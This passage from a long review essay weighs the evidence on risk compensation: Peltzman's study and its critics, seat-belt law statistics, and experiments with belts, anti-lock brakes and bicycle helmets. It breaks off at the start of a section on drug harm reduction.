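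In 2004, Elvik, another road-safety researcher, proposed a longer list of factors, including some that Hedlund's conditions do not directly cover. Elvik expects people to respond more to large engineering changes than to small ones, and more to measures that prevent accidents than to ones that only make injuries less severe. Vrolix cites several analyses that support the second prediction, including one that found more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for air bags.

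Seat belts are a difficult case for Hedlund's scheme. Drivers notice their belts and are free to speed up, but a belt doesn't make the car easier to drive. It is also unclear how many drivers feel safer because of the belt or want to go faster. Hedlund's scheme has no rule for weighing these facts, so it cannot settle whether belted drivers take more risk.

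## Death statistics before and after seat-belt laws

Theory doesn't settle whether belted drivers take more risk, so economists have looked at death records. If belts make drivers take more risk, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect, should rise with belt use.

### Peltzman's missing benefit

Peltzman's 1975 study, which started this line of research, examined US rules from the mid to late 1960s that required carmakers to fit safety devices, not laws that make people wear belts. The Fraser Institute's chapter *Regulation* (2023) lists the devices as belts for everyone in the car, a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to break through and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. The rules didn't require anyone to fasten the belts, and as late as 1985 only 19% of Americans did, according to Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological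 Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026).

Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about 17%. To test this, Peltzman estimated how the death rate had depended on economic conditions and other influences before regulation, and used the result to predict the rate in later years without regulation. He then compared the prediction with the actual rate.

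Peltzman found no overall benefit, concluding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Judging by the figures, regulation had saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians had died and drivers had had more non-fatal accidents. Measured against the expected 17%, the offset fraction is about 1. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a short book also published in 1975, he wrote more cautiously about drivers' behaviour, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

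A forecast like this depends heavily on the trend it extends. Suppose deaths per mile fall by 19% in the seven years after regulation. Maheshri and Winston put the average American decline from 1920 to 2010 at 3% a year. If deaths per mile would have fallen at that rate anyway, the forecast is also a 19% fall, and regulation seems to have achieved nothing. If the underlying decline was only 1% a year, the forecast is a 7% fall, and actual deaths per mile are 13% below the forecast level. The estimated offset fraction would then be about 0.2 instead of 1.

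### The early critics

Critics soon attacked the forecast. *Accident Analysis and Prevention* printed one critique with Peltzman's reply (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*). Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them unstable, which would make them useless for prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. The results of Peltzman's second analysis, which compared places instead of years, conflicted with those of the first on important factors.

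Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined different kinds of road user. A motorcyclist can die without a car being involved, so if more people take up motorcycling, deaths outside cars will rise even if car drivers behave as before. Robertson adjusted the model for whether cars and motorcycles were involved, and removed some indirect measures that he thought distorted it. In the revised model, regulation reduced deaths. Robertson concluded that car occupants had become much safer and that regulation had not affected pedestrian deaths.

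Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and, unlike Peltzman, found little or no offsetting. Federal auditors at the GAO estimated that the standards had saved about 28,230 car occupants by 1974, but they assumed that cars of every model year crash in proportion to their numbers on the road. That assumption rules out risk compensation, because drivers who took more risk in newer, safer cars would crash them disproportionately often. The GAO figure is therefore closer to the benefit expected if drivers don't change their behaviour than to the benefit realised.

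Peltzman replied to Robertson as well, but has since criticized the 1975 work himself. In the interview with Peltzman and Strong, he calls it "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it, though he still thinks the question was good. Both judgments seem about right, since the study showed that a safety rule could fail in this way, but its estimate of complete offsetting is too fragile to use.

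### Comparing American states

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts gave researchers a better test. New York's took effect in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every other state except New Hampshire had one. Some states chose primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Most began with secondary enforcement, which lets police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something else.

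Because the states passed seat-belt laws in different years, a researcher can compare the change in deaths in a state that has just passed a law with the change over the same period in states that have not. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affects the whole country in a given year, such as safer new cars, and of anything permanent about a state, such as its mountain roads.

Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, studied monthly deaths from January 1976 to June 1986 in the first eight states with seat-belt laws. Front-seat deaths fell by 8.7% after the laws took effect. The laws did not apply to back seats, so if drivers took more risks, rear passengers were exposed to the extra danger without the new protection. Their death rate did not change, and neither did the rate among people outside the car.

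In a 1991 analysis of all 50 states from 1975 to 1987, W. N. Evans and John Graham found that occupant deaths had fallen by about as much as engineers predicted. (W. N. Evans is not the Leonard Evans who proposed the feedback parameter.) They also found weak evidence of more deaths among some people outside cars, though the increase looked small compared with the number of lives saved. They warned that drivers might need several more years to adjust fully.

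### How many lives a point of belt use saves

These studies compared deaths with and without a law, but drivers respond to wearing a belt rather than to the law itself. For *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav therefore collected belt-use figures for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Most of the figures came from observers who counted belted drivers at junctions.

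Simply comparing these figures across states is badly misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. States with more belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars, which looks like strong evidence for Peltzman's claim. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer occupant deaths, and there was no longer any sign of extra harm to people outside cars.

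The remaining problem was that a state might promote belts because its roads were becoming more dangerous. Cohen and Einav dealt with this by using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary enforcement by about 22. This method works if the timing of a law was unrelated to trends in deaths. They argued that the timing depended mostly on politics and crowded legislative agendas, and they found no sign that rising deaths led states to pass laws.

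By this method, each extra percentage point of belt use saves about 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68% to 90%, a federal target at the time, would save between 1,500 and 3,000 people a year, depending on the form of the equation, compared with the 5,536 the government expected. Belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or among pedestrians alone. A smaller set of accident counts from 17 states over six years also showed no significant effect.

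In one version of the analysis, however, deaths among people outside cars rose by about 8% under primary enforcement. Cohen and Einav doubted that compensation caused the rise, because it disappeared in another version and did not match their results for belt use, but they had no other explanation.

Two later studies covered longer periods. One of them, *Risk compensation or risk reduction?* (Houston and Richardson, 2007), used annual state data from 1985 to 2002 and found that people both inside and outside cars became safer as belt use rose. If that is right, belts may even make drivers more careful.

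In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's results on the effect of the laws, then extended the data to 2019, which added 21 states that had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give wrong estimates when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The main results showed no detectable change in deaths outside cars.

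Some of their alternative versions give critics of Peltzman less support. When they gave more weight to states with more people, deaths outside cars rose significantly, in the statistical sense, after a move from secondary to primary enforcement in three versions out of four. From 1983 to 1997 the rise was about 14%, and the extra deaths outnumbered the occupants saved. With data to 2019, the rise was only about 3%, too small to distinguish from chance, and six occupants were saved for each extra death outside a car. A real response by drivers should not depend this much on the choice of years, but the result is a reason not to treat harm to third parties as disproved.

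| Study | Period and places | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenaar and colleagues | 1976–1986, first eight states | Front seats down 8.7% | No change |
| Evans and Graham | 1975–1987, 50 states | Down about as much as engineers predicted | Weak signs of a rise |
| Cohen and Einav | 1983–1997, 50 states and DC | Down about 6% (primary) or 4% (secondary) | No clear change |
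| Houston and Richardson | 1985–2002, states | Down | Down |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1983–2019, 50 states and DC | Down 5% to 9% (primary) | No clear change in most versions |

### The dispute over Britain's law

Britain made front-seat belts compulsory on 31 January 1983, at first for a three-year trial. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*, a study by government researchers, found clear reductions in casualties among drivers and front-seat passengers after allowing for trends, seasons and traffic.

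John Adams, the geographer who proposed the risk thermostat, did not accept that belt laws had saved lives. His case, as summarised in a book review published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, was that governments had predicted dramatic falls in deaths but there was no convincing proof that the laws had produced any. He thought belted drivers drove more aggressively and shifted the danger to other people, so the laws might have changed who died but not the total number of deaths.

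In May 1985, before the trial ended, a transport minister, Lynda Chalker, told Parliament that she had asked two statisticians, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent assessment. According to Hansard (1985), the official record, the assessment was to include cyclists and pedestrians.

*The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) splits a monthly series of casualties into a trend and a seasonal pattern, both of which may drift over time, and estimates how far the series shifted when the law began. Unlike Peltzman's forecast, this method does not assume that a fixed trend would have continued for years.

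*Trial Goes Full Circle*, a trade-press report in Commercial Motor, quotes their results for deaths and serious injuries combined. These fell by 23% among car drivers and 20% among drivers of light goods vehicles. Among people the law did not protect, they rose by 3% for rear-seat passengers and 5% for cyclists and fell by 0.5% for pedestrians, but none of these three changes was statistically significant.

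The figures for deaths alone are less reassuring. In their survey of earlier work, Cohen and Einav list Harvey and Durbin among researchers who found a significant increase in deaths outside cars. This result and the one for deaths and serious injuries combined can both be true. Serious injuries far outnumber deaths, so they dominate the combined figure and make it less subject to chance. But if belted drivers went faster, some serious injuries might become deaths, and the combined figure would not show the change.

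The British evidence is harder to interpret because the law that introduced compulsory belts also changed the rules on drink-driving and learner motorcyclists, as TRL, a British transport research laboratory, points out. If the new breath tests kept drunk drivers off the road, they would have saved both occupants and pedestrians. Some of the 23% might then be due to the tests, as a sceptic like Adams could argue. The tests might also have offset some harm to pedestrians from belted drivers, keeping the number of pedestrian casualties steady. Even a good time-series method cannot separate these effects with only one country and one starting date, so the American comparisons are stronger.

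The evidence contradicts Adams's broader claim that belt laws save nobody overall, because a 5% rise among cyclists is too small to cancel a 23% fall among drivers. His claim that some of the risk moves to people outside the car is harder to dismiss.

### Why a small gain need not mean compensation

Seat-belt laws often save fewer people than officials expect. Dee (1998), in *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status*, called this an enigma because the laws had sharply raised belt use. Risk compensation would explain it, but so would selective belt use, in which the most careful drivers buckle up first.

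Suppose that 100 unbelted drivers die in a region each year. The careful half of the region's drivers account for 20 of the deaths, and the reckless half account for the other 80. A new law persuades only the careful half to wear belts, which cut the risk of death by 45%. An engineer who sees belt use rise from zero to 50% would expect it to save 22.5 lives a year, half of the 45 that would be saved if everyone wore belts. The law actually saves 9, which is 45% of 20, so the offset fraction is 0.6 even though nobody has changed how they drive. If the reckless half later start wearing belts too, that saves another 36 lives a year, compared with the 22.5 the engineer would expect from the same rise in use.

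American records show that unbelted people crash more. In 2024, observers found 91% of front-seat occupants wearing belts, according to *Seat belts*, a page by IIHS, an insurer-funded research body. If belted and unbelted people had equally dangerous crashes, and belts cut the risk of death by 45% to 60%, then about 80% to 85% of the dead would have been belted. But in IIHS figures for 2023, only 45% of those aged 13 and over who died in passenger vehicles were confirmed to have been wearing belts. To produce that share, unbelted people would need to have potentially fatal crashes five to seven times as often as belted people. The true ratio is probably lower, because fewer people wear belts in back seats, observers work in daylight, and investigators cannot always tell whether a dead person wore a belt.

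Selective use would also help explain why officials expected more lives saved than Cohen and Einav did. The official estimate relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use on the road. If use is selective, an extra percentage point of belt use should save more lives when most people already wear belts. Cohen and Einav looked for this direct sign of selection but did not find it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

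The expected benefit may be too high. Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most research on car safety overstates how much safety devices help. Crash tests leave out the driver's choices, and police reports cover only people who crashed. They also criticise Leonard Evans's well-known method of comparing a belted and an unbelted person in the same car, because it includes only people who travel with someone of the opposite habit. They compare estimates of mostly 40% to 60% from crash tests and crash records with figures of 10% or less from the state comparisons, and attribute the gap to selection and offsetting.

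That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the larger figures are for one person who puts on a belt, while the smaller ones are for a whole state after a law that persuades only some people to do so. Leonard Evans points out in *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) that the fall in deaths across a population can equal a belt's full effectiveness only if everyone wears one. Before the laws, average belt use was about 30%, and primary enforcement added 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, occupants' average risk should fall from 1 − (0.45 × 0.30) to 1 − (0.45 × 0.52), or from 0.865 to 0.766, a drop of about 11%. Anderson and colleagues found a drop of 5% to 9%, which is still less than expected, but the shortfall is much smaller than the gap between 50% and 10%.

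Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2%. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because other things changed too. The comparison also uses total deaths, which the LibreTexts teaching text *Automobile Safety Regulation* warns against because people drive more miles over time.

### The offset fractions that the death records allow

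Occupant deaths fell by 5% to 9% under primary laws, against an expected 11%, so the offset fraction is between about 0.2 and 0.55. If belts cut the risk of death by 35% instead of 45%, the expected fall is under 9%, and the range becomes roughly −0.05 to 0.4. Cohen and Einav's estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 lives saved, against the official 5,536, gives a range of 0.46 to 0.73. All these figures count the effect of selective belt use as offsetting, so they are better read as upper limits on compensation.

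Deaths outside cars provide a check on whether compensation explains the shortfall. If compensation alone caused a shortfall of 0.2 to 0.55, newly belted drivers would have to crash about 17% to 45% more often. They make up 22% of drivers, so pedestrian deaths should rise by roughly 4% to 10%. Anderson and colleagues' main estimate for primary laws is a fall of about 4%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. A simpler way of classifying the laws gives a fall of about 7%, with an upper limit between zero and a 7% rise. These estimates are evidence against the larger amounts of compensation but cannot exclude the smaller ones.

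The table compares the extra deaths outside cars with the number of occupants saved. The ranges in brackets are 95% margins of error that include uncertainty in the deaths outside cars but not in the number of occupants saved.

| Evidence | Offset fraction, occupants only | Extra deaths outside cars per 100 occupants saved |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1960s car standards | Below 1 | About 100 |
| Evans and Graham, belt laws to 1987 | Near 0 | Few, and uncertain |
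| Cohen and Einav, belt use to 1997 | 0.46 to 0.73 | 13 (13 fewer to 40 more) |
| Anderson and colleagues, primary laws to 2019 | 0.2 to 0.55 | 10 fewer (50 fewer to 30 more) |

The main estimates for primary laws to 2019 give an offset fraction of about 0.1 when everyone on the road is counted. The fraction rises to about 0.8 if the smallest estimated gain for occupants is combined with the largest plausible loss for others, and falls to about −0.2 with the most favourable combination.

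## Experiments and road observation with belts and helmets

Researchers can measure speed, following distance or risky choices directly, on public roads or in experiments, to find out whether drivers take more risks when wearing a belt. Death records don't include this information. Direct measurements help with the main difficulty in studies of belt laws, which is that selective belt use and risk compensation could both explain why a law saved fewer lives than expected. But a higher speed is only a sign of extra risk, and researchers can't estimate from it how many more people will die.

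### Watching drivers on public roads

The simplest method is to compare belted and unbelted drivers in the same traffic. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) recorded belt use and the gaps between vehicles on a freeway near Detroit. Unbelted drivers followed more closely than belted ones, and more of them left a gap of a second or less. Risk compensation predicts the opposite, but the result is poor evidence against it because cautious people may both wear belts and keep their distance.

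A new law avoids this problem because it changes belt use among people who had not chosen to wear a belt. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, compared Newfoundland, where belt use rose from 16% of drivers to 77% after a law, with Nova Scotia, which had no new law and no change in belt use. The measures included speed, following distance, the gaps drivers left when turning, and their responses to yellow lights. The only change in Newfoundland's drivers relative to Nova Scotia's was that they drove more slowly on four-lane expressways.

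This is a fairly demanding test because the law changed the behavior of 61% of drivers. If each of them had driven 3 km/h faster, the average speed would have risen by about 1.8 km/h. The American laws with primary enforcement raised belt use by only about 22 percentage points, so the same response there would have raised the average speed by less than 0.7 km/h, which observers could easily miss.

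The English results are more mixed. Eight to nine months after the British law took effect, drivers took sharp bends more slowly than they had a year earlier. On straight two-lane roads, women drove faster than before, but men's speeds did not change. Following distances and speeds on four-lane roads did not change either. The two differences are in opposite directions, and with this many comparisons, one or two could easily be chance.

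### Go-karts with and without a belt

Observers at the roadside cannot compare the same driver in two conditions. Streff's doctoral dissertation, *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (1986), reported an experiment that allowed comparisons both between drivers and within the same driver. The experiment later appeared in a journal article, *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, which Streff wrote with the psychologist E. Scott Geller.

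Fifty-six students drove a five-horsepower go-kart around an oval clay track for 15 laps, took a break and drove 15 more. Streff randomly assigned them to four groups: one wore a belt throughout, one never wore it, one put it on at the break and one took it off then. Streff told them to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed, and stressed that this was not a contest.

In the first 15 laps, belted and unbelted students drove at about the same speed. Everyone tended to get faster with practice, but the students who put a belt on at the break sped up more than those who had worn one all along. The students who took their belts off did not slow down.

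Streff explains this as a contrast effect, meaning that people notice the protection only when they can compare having it with not having it. The students' ratings of safety, on a scale from 1 to 7, fit this explanation. In the first phase, belted drivers gave an average of 5.68 and unbelted drivers 5.21, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second phase, when half the students had just switched, the averages were 6.00 and 5.01, a statistically significant difference.

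This experiment is weaker evidence of risk compensation than researchers often suggest when they cite it as a demonstration. The natural comparison is between students who put a belt on after the first phase and students who never wore one, because both groups began under the same conditions. Their improvements did not differ significantly. The significant difference was between the students who put a belt on and those who wore one throughout.

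The students who put belts on had started as the slowest of the four groups, probably by chance, and were still the slowest after buckling up. They may simply have had more room to improve.

Streff doubts that the effect is strong enough to show up on ordinary roads. Two-thirds of the students said they had wanted to go fast because it was fun or exciting. The track was also so bumpy that the belt stayed locked much of the time, and the students could feel it holding them in the seat. Drivers on a smooth road hardly feel a car belt. The students' ten-minute drive to the track, in ordinary cars, was a small test of whether the effect appears on roads. Those who wore belts took about as long as those who did not, though the students had chosen for themselves whether to wear one.

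### Unbelted drivers who buckled up

Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, made a similar comparison on a Dutch freeway, using a car fitted with measuring instruments. People who did not normally wear belts made the trip twice, once with a belt and once without. Habitual wearers kept theirs on for every trip. The drivers also performed a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle.

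According to Vrolix, the habitual non-wearers drove faster when they had to wear a belt. Janssen tested the drivers again a year later, and those who had begun wearing belts showed signs of further adaptation, driving faster and tending to follow more closely. *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger* (Emous, 1990), an article in a Dutch research magazine, reports Janssen's conclusion that feeling safe in a belt makes people drive faster and less safely.

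This is the best behavioural evidence that belts lead to risk compensation. It comes from real driving, it compares drivers with themselves, and the follow-up suggests that the response persists once drivers are used to the belt. But drivers asked to make the same trip with and without a belt can easily guess what the study is about.

Janssen's result and the one from Newfoundland could both be right if drivers respond to wearing a belt but the response offsets little of the belt's benefit. Instruments in one car can detect a small change in one person's speed that would be lost among the differences between thousands of passing cars.

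### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. The standard example of drivers compensating for these brakes is a trial with taxi drivers in Munich, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without the brakes, so differences between the two groups should not come from careful drivers choosing safer cars.

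The taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than those without, though the difference could have been chance. According to Vrolix's summary of the observations, drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a later year, the same company's two groups of taxis had similar accident rates overall, but those with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

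Summaries of the trial tend to leave out its limits. Aschenbrenner and Biehl collected the accident data from 1981 to 1983 and the data on driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986, so they did not observe the driving that led to those accidents. They also found more cases of extreme braking in the taxis with anti-lock brakes, but this could partly reflect what the brakes allow a driver to do. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and have a financial reason to hurry, so they have more chance than most motorists to learn what new brakes can do and more reason to exploit it.

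Researchers in Oslo also found differences among taxi drivers when they filmed taxis travelling between the city and the airport for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997). Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, which makes the gap about 13 metres shorter at 80 km/h. The taxis were already in service, so the drivers with anti-lock brakes may have differed from the others to begin with.

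In a Canadian experiment with 81 drivers, Grant and Smiley found that those who had been shown how anti-lock brakes improve control drove faster through a curve, accelerated harder and pressed the brake pedal harder. The demonstration made the advantage obvious, but it may also have led the drivers to think they were supposed to use it.

### Two months in an instrumented car

Ordinary motorists responded quite differently. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people cars for two months, with anti-lock brakes working for one month and conventional brakes for the other. Instruments in the cars recorded how the drivers drove on public roads.

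Brake type made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. The method did detect the expected differences between drivers of different ages, so it was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

This matters because American crash records had looked like a clear case of offsetting. With anti-lock brakes, fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads had fallen by 24%, but fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road had risen by 28%. Faster driving would explain the rise, but so would other things, such as drivers misunderstanding the brakes. In a 1998 telephone survey by the same research programme, drivers often misinterpreted how the brake pedal feels when the system switches on, which could lead them to react wrongly in an emergency.

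Many people in the survey also didn't know what the brakes did, or even whether their own cars had them. This is probably why the drivers in the two-month study did not respond to the brakes. Anti-lock brakes work only during hard braking, so a motorist who rarely brakes hard can drive for a month without feeling any difference. A driver who has been shown the difference, or who drives a taxi all day, is better able to take advantage of it.

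### A helmet in a computer game

The best-known helmet experiment took place indoors, without a bicycle. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. The participants wore a fake eye tracker, which was attached to a bicycle helmet for 39 of them and to a baseball cap for the other 41.

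The participants then played a game in which each press of a button pumped up a balloon on a screen and added to their imaginary winnings. They could stop and bank the money at any time, but if the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned on it. Each person played with 30 balloons, and the score was the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

People in helmets averaged 40.4 pumps and people in caps 31.1, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The helmet group also scored higher on a thrill-seeking questionnaire, 23.2 out of 40 against 18.8. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

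Even if the effect is real, it isn't risk compensation in the sense used here, because a helmet doesn't reduce the loss from a burst balloon. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind, and that these made people more willing to take risks in general. That would be more worrying, because protection against one danger could lead people to take other risks that it doesn't reduce.

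It is also doubtful whether extra pumps in this game show recklessness. The balloon could burst at any point from 1 to 128 pumps. If every point is equally likely, someone who plans to stop after k pumps will earn on average

k × (1 − k/128)

units per balloon. That is about 23.5 for 31 pumps, 27.5 for 40 pumps and 32 for 64 pumps, which is the best possible plan. The average number of pumps on unburst balloons is only a rough guide to a player's plan, but both groups seem to have been too cautious, and the helmet group was closer to the best strategy.

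### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen object that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and who was wearing a helmet. The experimenters spent some time fitting the device and pretending to calibrate it, and could have unintentionally conveyed their expectations. The participants may also have been students who knew about the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research. Radun and Lajunen find it odd that the helmet had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which is meant to measure a lasting personality trait, than on the game. They accept that nobody can now tell whether the experimenters influenced the results.

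Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to repeat and extend the experiment with 40 people in Germany, half of them in helmets. Participants played a different game, for real money. On each turn, they chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one that paid, for example, either 5 or 6 cents. Every gamble paid 5.5 cents on average, so taking more risks did not raise expected winnings.

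The helmet group did not take more risks overall, and the two groups had almost the same thrill-seeking scores, 22.5 and 22.1. But Schmidt and colleagues found that people in helmets chose the risky gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was, while the control group avoided it more when the alternative was very safe. Against the safest option, the helmet group chose the risky gamble 49% of the time and the control group 26%.

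They also recorded brain activity and found that a signal associated with cognitive control was weaker in the helmet group. They propose that helmets relax people's control over risky decisions. But the strength of the signal was unrelated to how often a person chose the risky gamble, so the proposed link has little support.

This replication used a different game from the original study, and its control group wore no baseball cap. With only 20 people in each group, it had less than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one in the balloon game. So it does not refute Gamble and Walker, but the nearly identical thrill-seeking scores make their questionnaire result look doubtful. The experimenters again knew who was wearing a helmet, which was the main objection to the original study.

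### Cyclists riding downhill

In a 2011 experiment by Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg and a 2013 follow-up by Fyhri and Phillips, cyclists rode down a hill with and without a helmet while the researchers measured their speed. According to Gamble and Walker, cyclists who normally wore helmets rode more cautiously without one, but those who did not normally wear helmets rode no faster with one.

The regular wearers may ride more slowly without a helmet because they lose the sense of protection that usually makes them ride faster, or simply because they feel uneasy without something they are used to. In the 2013 study, participants also had to steer with one hand, to make any difference between the two rides larger, and this could have made the regular wearers more nervous than on a normal ride.

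Occasional wearers matter more to a decision about a helmet law, because they are the people whose behaviour it would change. They showed no sign of compensation on their first rides, but the experiment cannot show whether they would speed up after months of wearing a helmet.

The go-kart drivers showed the opposite pattern. They may have sped up when they gained a belt, but they did not slow down when they lost one. If people simply adjusted their risk-taking to their current level of protection, both experiments should have found a change in both directions.

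Most other helmet studies do not support risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, a 2019 systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, found 23 relevant studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets increase risky behaviour, three had mixed results and two supported it. In many of the studies, helmet wearers were the safer riders.

That lopsided count exaggerates the case against compensation. Comparisons of voluntary helmet wearers with non-wearers have the same fault as the Detroit freeway study. If careful cyclists are more likely to wear helmets, they could take somewhat more risk because of the helmet and still ride more safely than other cyclists. The count also gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. The review is a good reason to reject the claim that helmets make typical cyclists reckless, but a weaker reason to think that helmets have no effect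 on how much risk cyclists take.

### How other road users respond

Drivers may treat a cyclist differently because of a helmet, even if the cyclist rides the same way as before. In a 2007 study, Ian Walker rode a bicycle fitted with a distance sensor, sometimes wearing a helmet and sometimes not. Drivers passed about 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore the helmet.

A helmet protects the cyclist, not the driver, so a driver's response to it isn't risk compensation by the protected person. Drivers might assume that a helmeted cyclist is more experienced and less likely to swerve, or that a collision would do less harm. Either way, the driver's decision would reduce the cyclist's safety.

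Radun and Lajunen point out that Walker knew when he was wearing the helmet. If he moved his head more without it, for example, drivers might have expected him to turn and given him more room. They call this pure speculation, but the design can't rule it out.

Olivier and Walter reanalysed Walker's data in 2013 and reached a different conclusion. They looked at whether a driver passed within one metre, rather than at the average distance, and found no association between helmet use and these close passes. They reasoned that a driver who leaves 1.5 metres instead of 1.6 puts the cyclist in little extra danger.

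Walker and Robinson replied in 2019 that sorting the distances into two groups throws away most of the information and makes a real difference harder to detect. This is a fair point. The original data do show a small difference in average distance, and failing to find an increase in close passes doesn't prove there was none. But Olivier and Walter were right to ask about close passes, because the average distance is a poor guide to how many cyclists will be hit. Reanalysis also can't fix the fact that all the passes involved a single rider who knew what he was wearing.

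Anti-lock brakes show that other road users can cancel a benefit without changing their behaviour. Vrolix describes a study by Leonard Evans and Gerrish of two-vehicle crashes in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. They probably stopped faster than the cars behind them could. The offset fraction for such crashes would be close to 1, even if every driver was as careful as before.

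### Comparing people with themselves

*Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, argues that the only direct test of risk compensation is to compare how the same people act with and without protection. The results so far do not divide neatly between studies that make this comparison and studies that don't.

| Study | Comparison | Extra risk with protection? |
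|---|---|---|
| Lund and Zador, belts | One province before and after a law, with a control province | No |
| Streff, belts | Different people, assigned at random | No |
| Streff, belts | Same people, before and after a switch | Possibly, when they put a belt on |
| Janssen, belts | Same people | Yes |
| Munich taxis, anti-lock brakes | Different people, assigned at random | Yes |
| Mazzae and colleagues, anti-lock brakes | Same people | No |
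| Gamble and Walker, helmets | Different people, assigned at random | Yes, in a game |
| Schmidt and colleagues, helmets | Different people, assigned at random | Not overall |
| Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, helmets | Same people | Only among regular wearers |

Within-person comparisons are more precise because people differ a great deal in how fast they like to drive, which can hide a small effect of the belt when different people are compared. In Streff's experiment, the time to complete 15 laps had a standard deviation of about 24 seconds between drivers. With 28 belted and 28 unbelted students, the average times would have had to differ by about 13 seconds, or roughly 5%, to be statistically significant. The lack of a difference in the first phase therefore doesn't rule out a modest response to the belt. The change in a driver's time from one phase to the next varied only half as much,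 so comparing changes between groups of that size could detect a difference of about 6 seconds.

Streff's contrast effect would be another kind of advantage. If people respond only when they can feel the difference protection makes, a study of people who have known only one condition will miss the response, however many take part. This could explain why Janssen found compensation and the Detroit study did not. It does not explain the Newfoundland result, where most drivers had recently started wearing belts, unless the contrast fades within weeks or a car belt is too unobtrusive to create much contrast.

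The disadvantage of testing the same people in both conditions is that they usually know what the researcher is comparing. They may drive faster with the belt because they think they are supposed to. Gamble and Walker point out that their own experiment differed from the downhill rides in this respect, since their participants each wore only one kind of headgear and did not know that the choice mattered.

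The evidence best fits the idea that people respond to a safeguard when they can feel or have learned what it does for them, as Hedlund's conditions would suggest, and have something to gain by using it. Munich's taxi drivers met both conditions, while American motorists who hardly noticed their brakes did not. Streff proposed testing the role of contrast by having people drive with and without a belt on successive days instead of a few minutes apart. If the extra speed disappeared, that would be because drivers no longer had a fresh comparison, and a law that makes people wear belts every day would produce little of this effect.

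## Studies of drug harm reduction

Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous for people who continue to use drugs. Critics worry that people will respond by using more drugs or more dangerous ones, much as Peltzman thought drivers would respond to safer cars by taking more risks. The dispute has centred on opioids, which include heroin, fentanyl and many prescription painkillers. Opioid overdoses killed over 42,000 people in the United States in 2016.

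### What naloxone and clean needles do

Opioids slow breathing, and an overdose can stop it. Naloxone blocks the opioid's effect and restores breathing if someone gives it in time, as an injection or a nasal spray. A person who has overdosed usually can't take it without help, so it mostly protects people who are with someone else.

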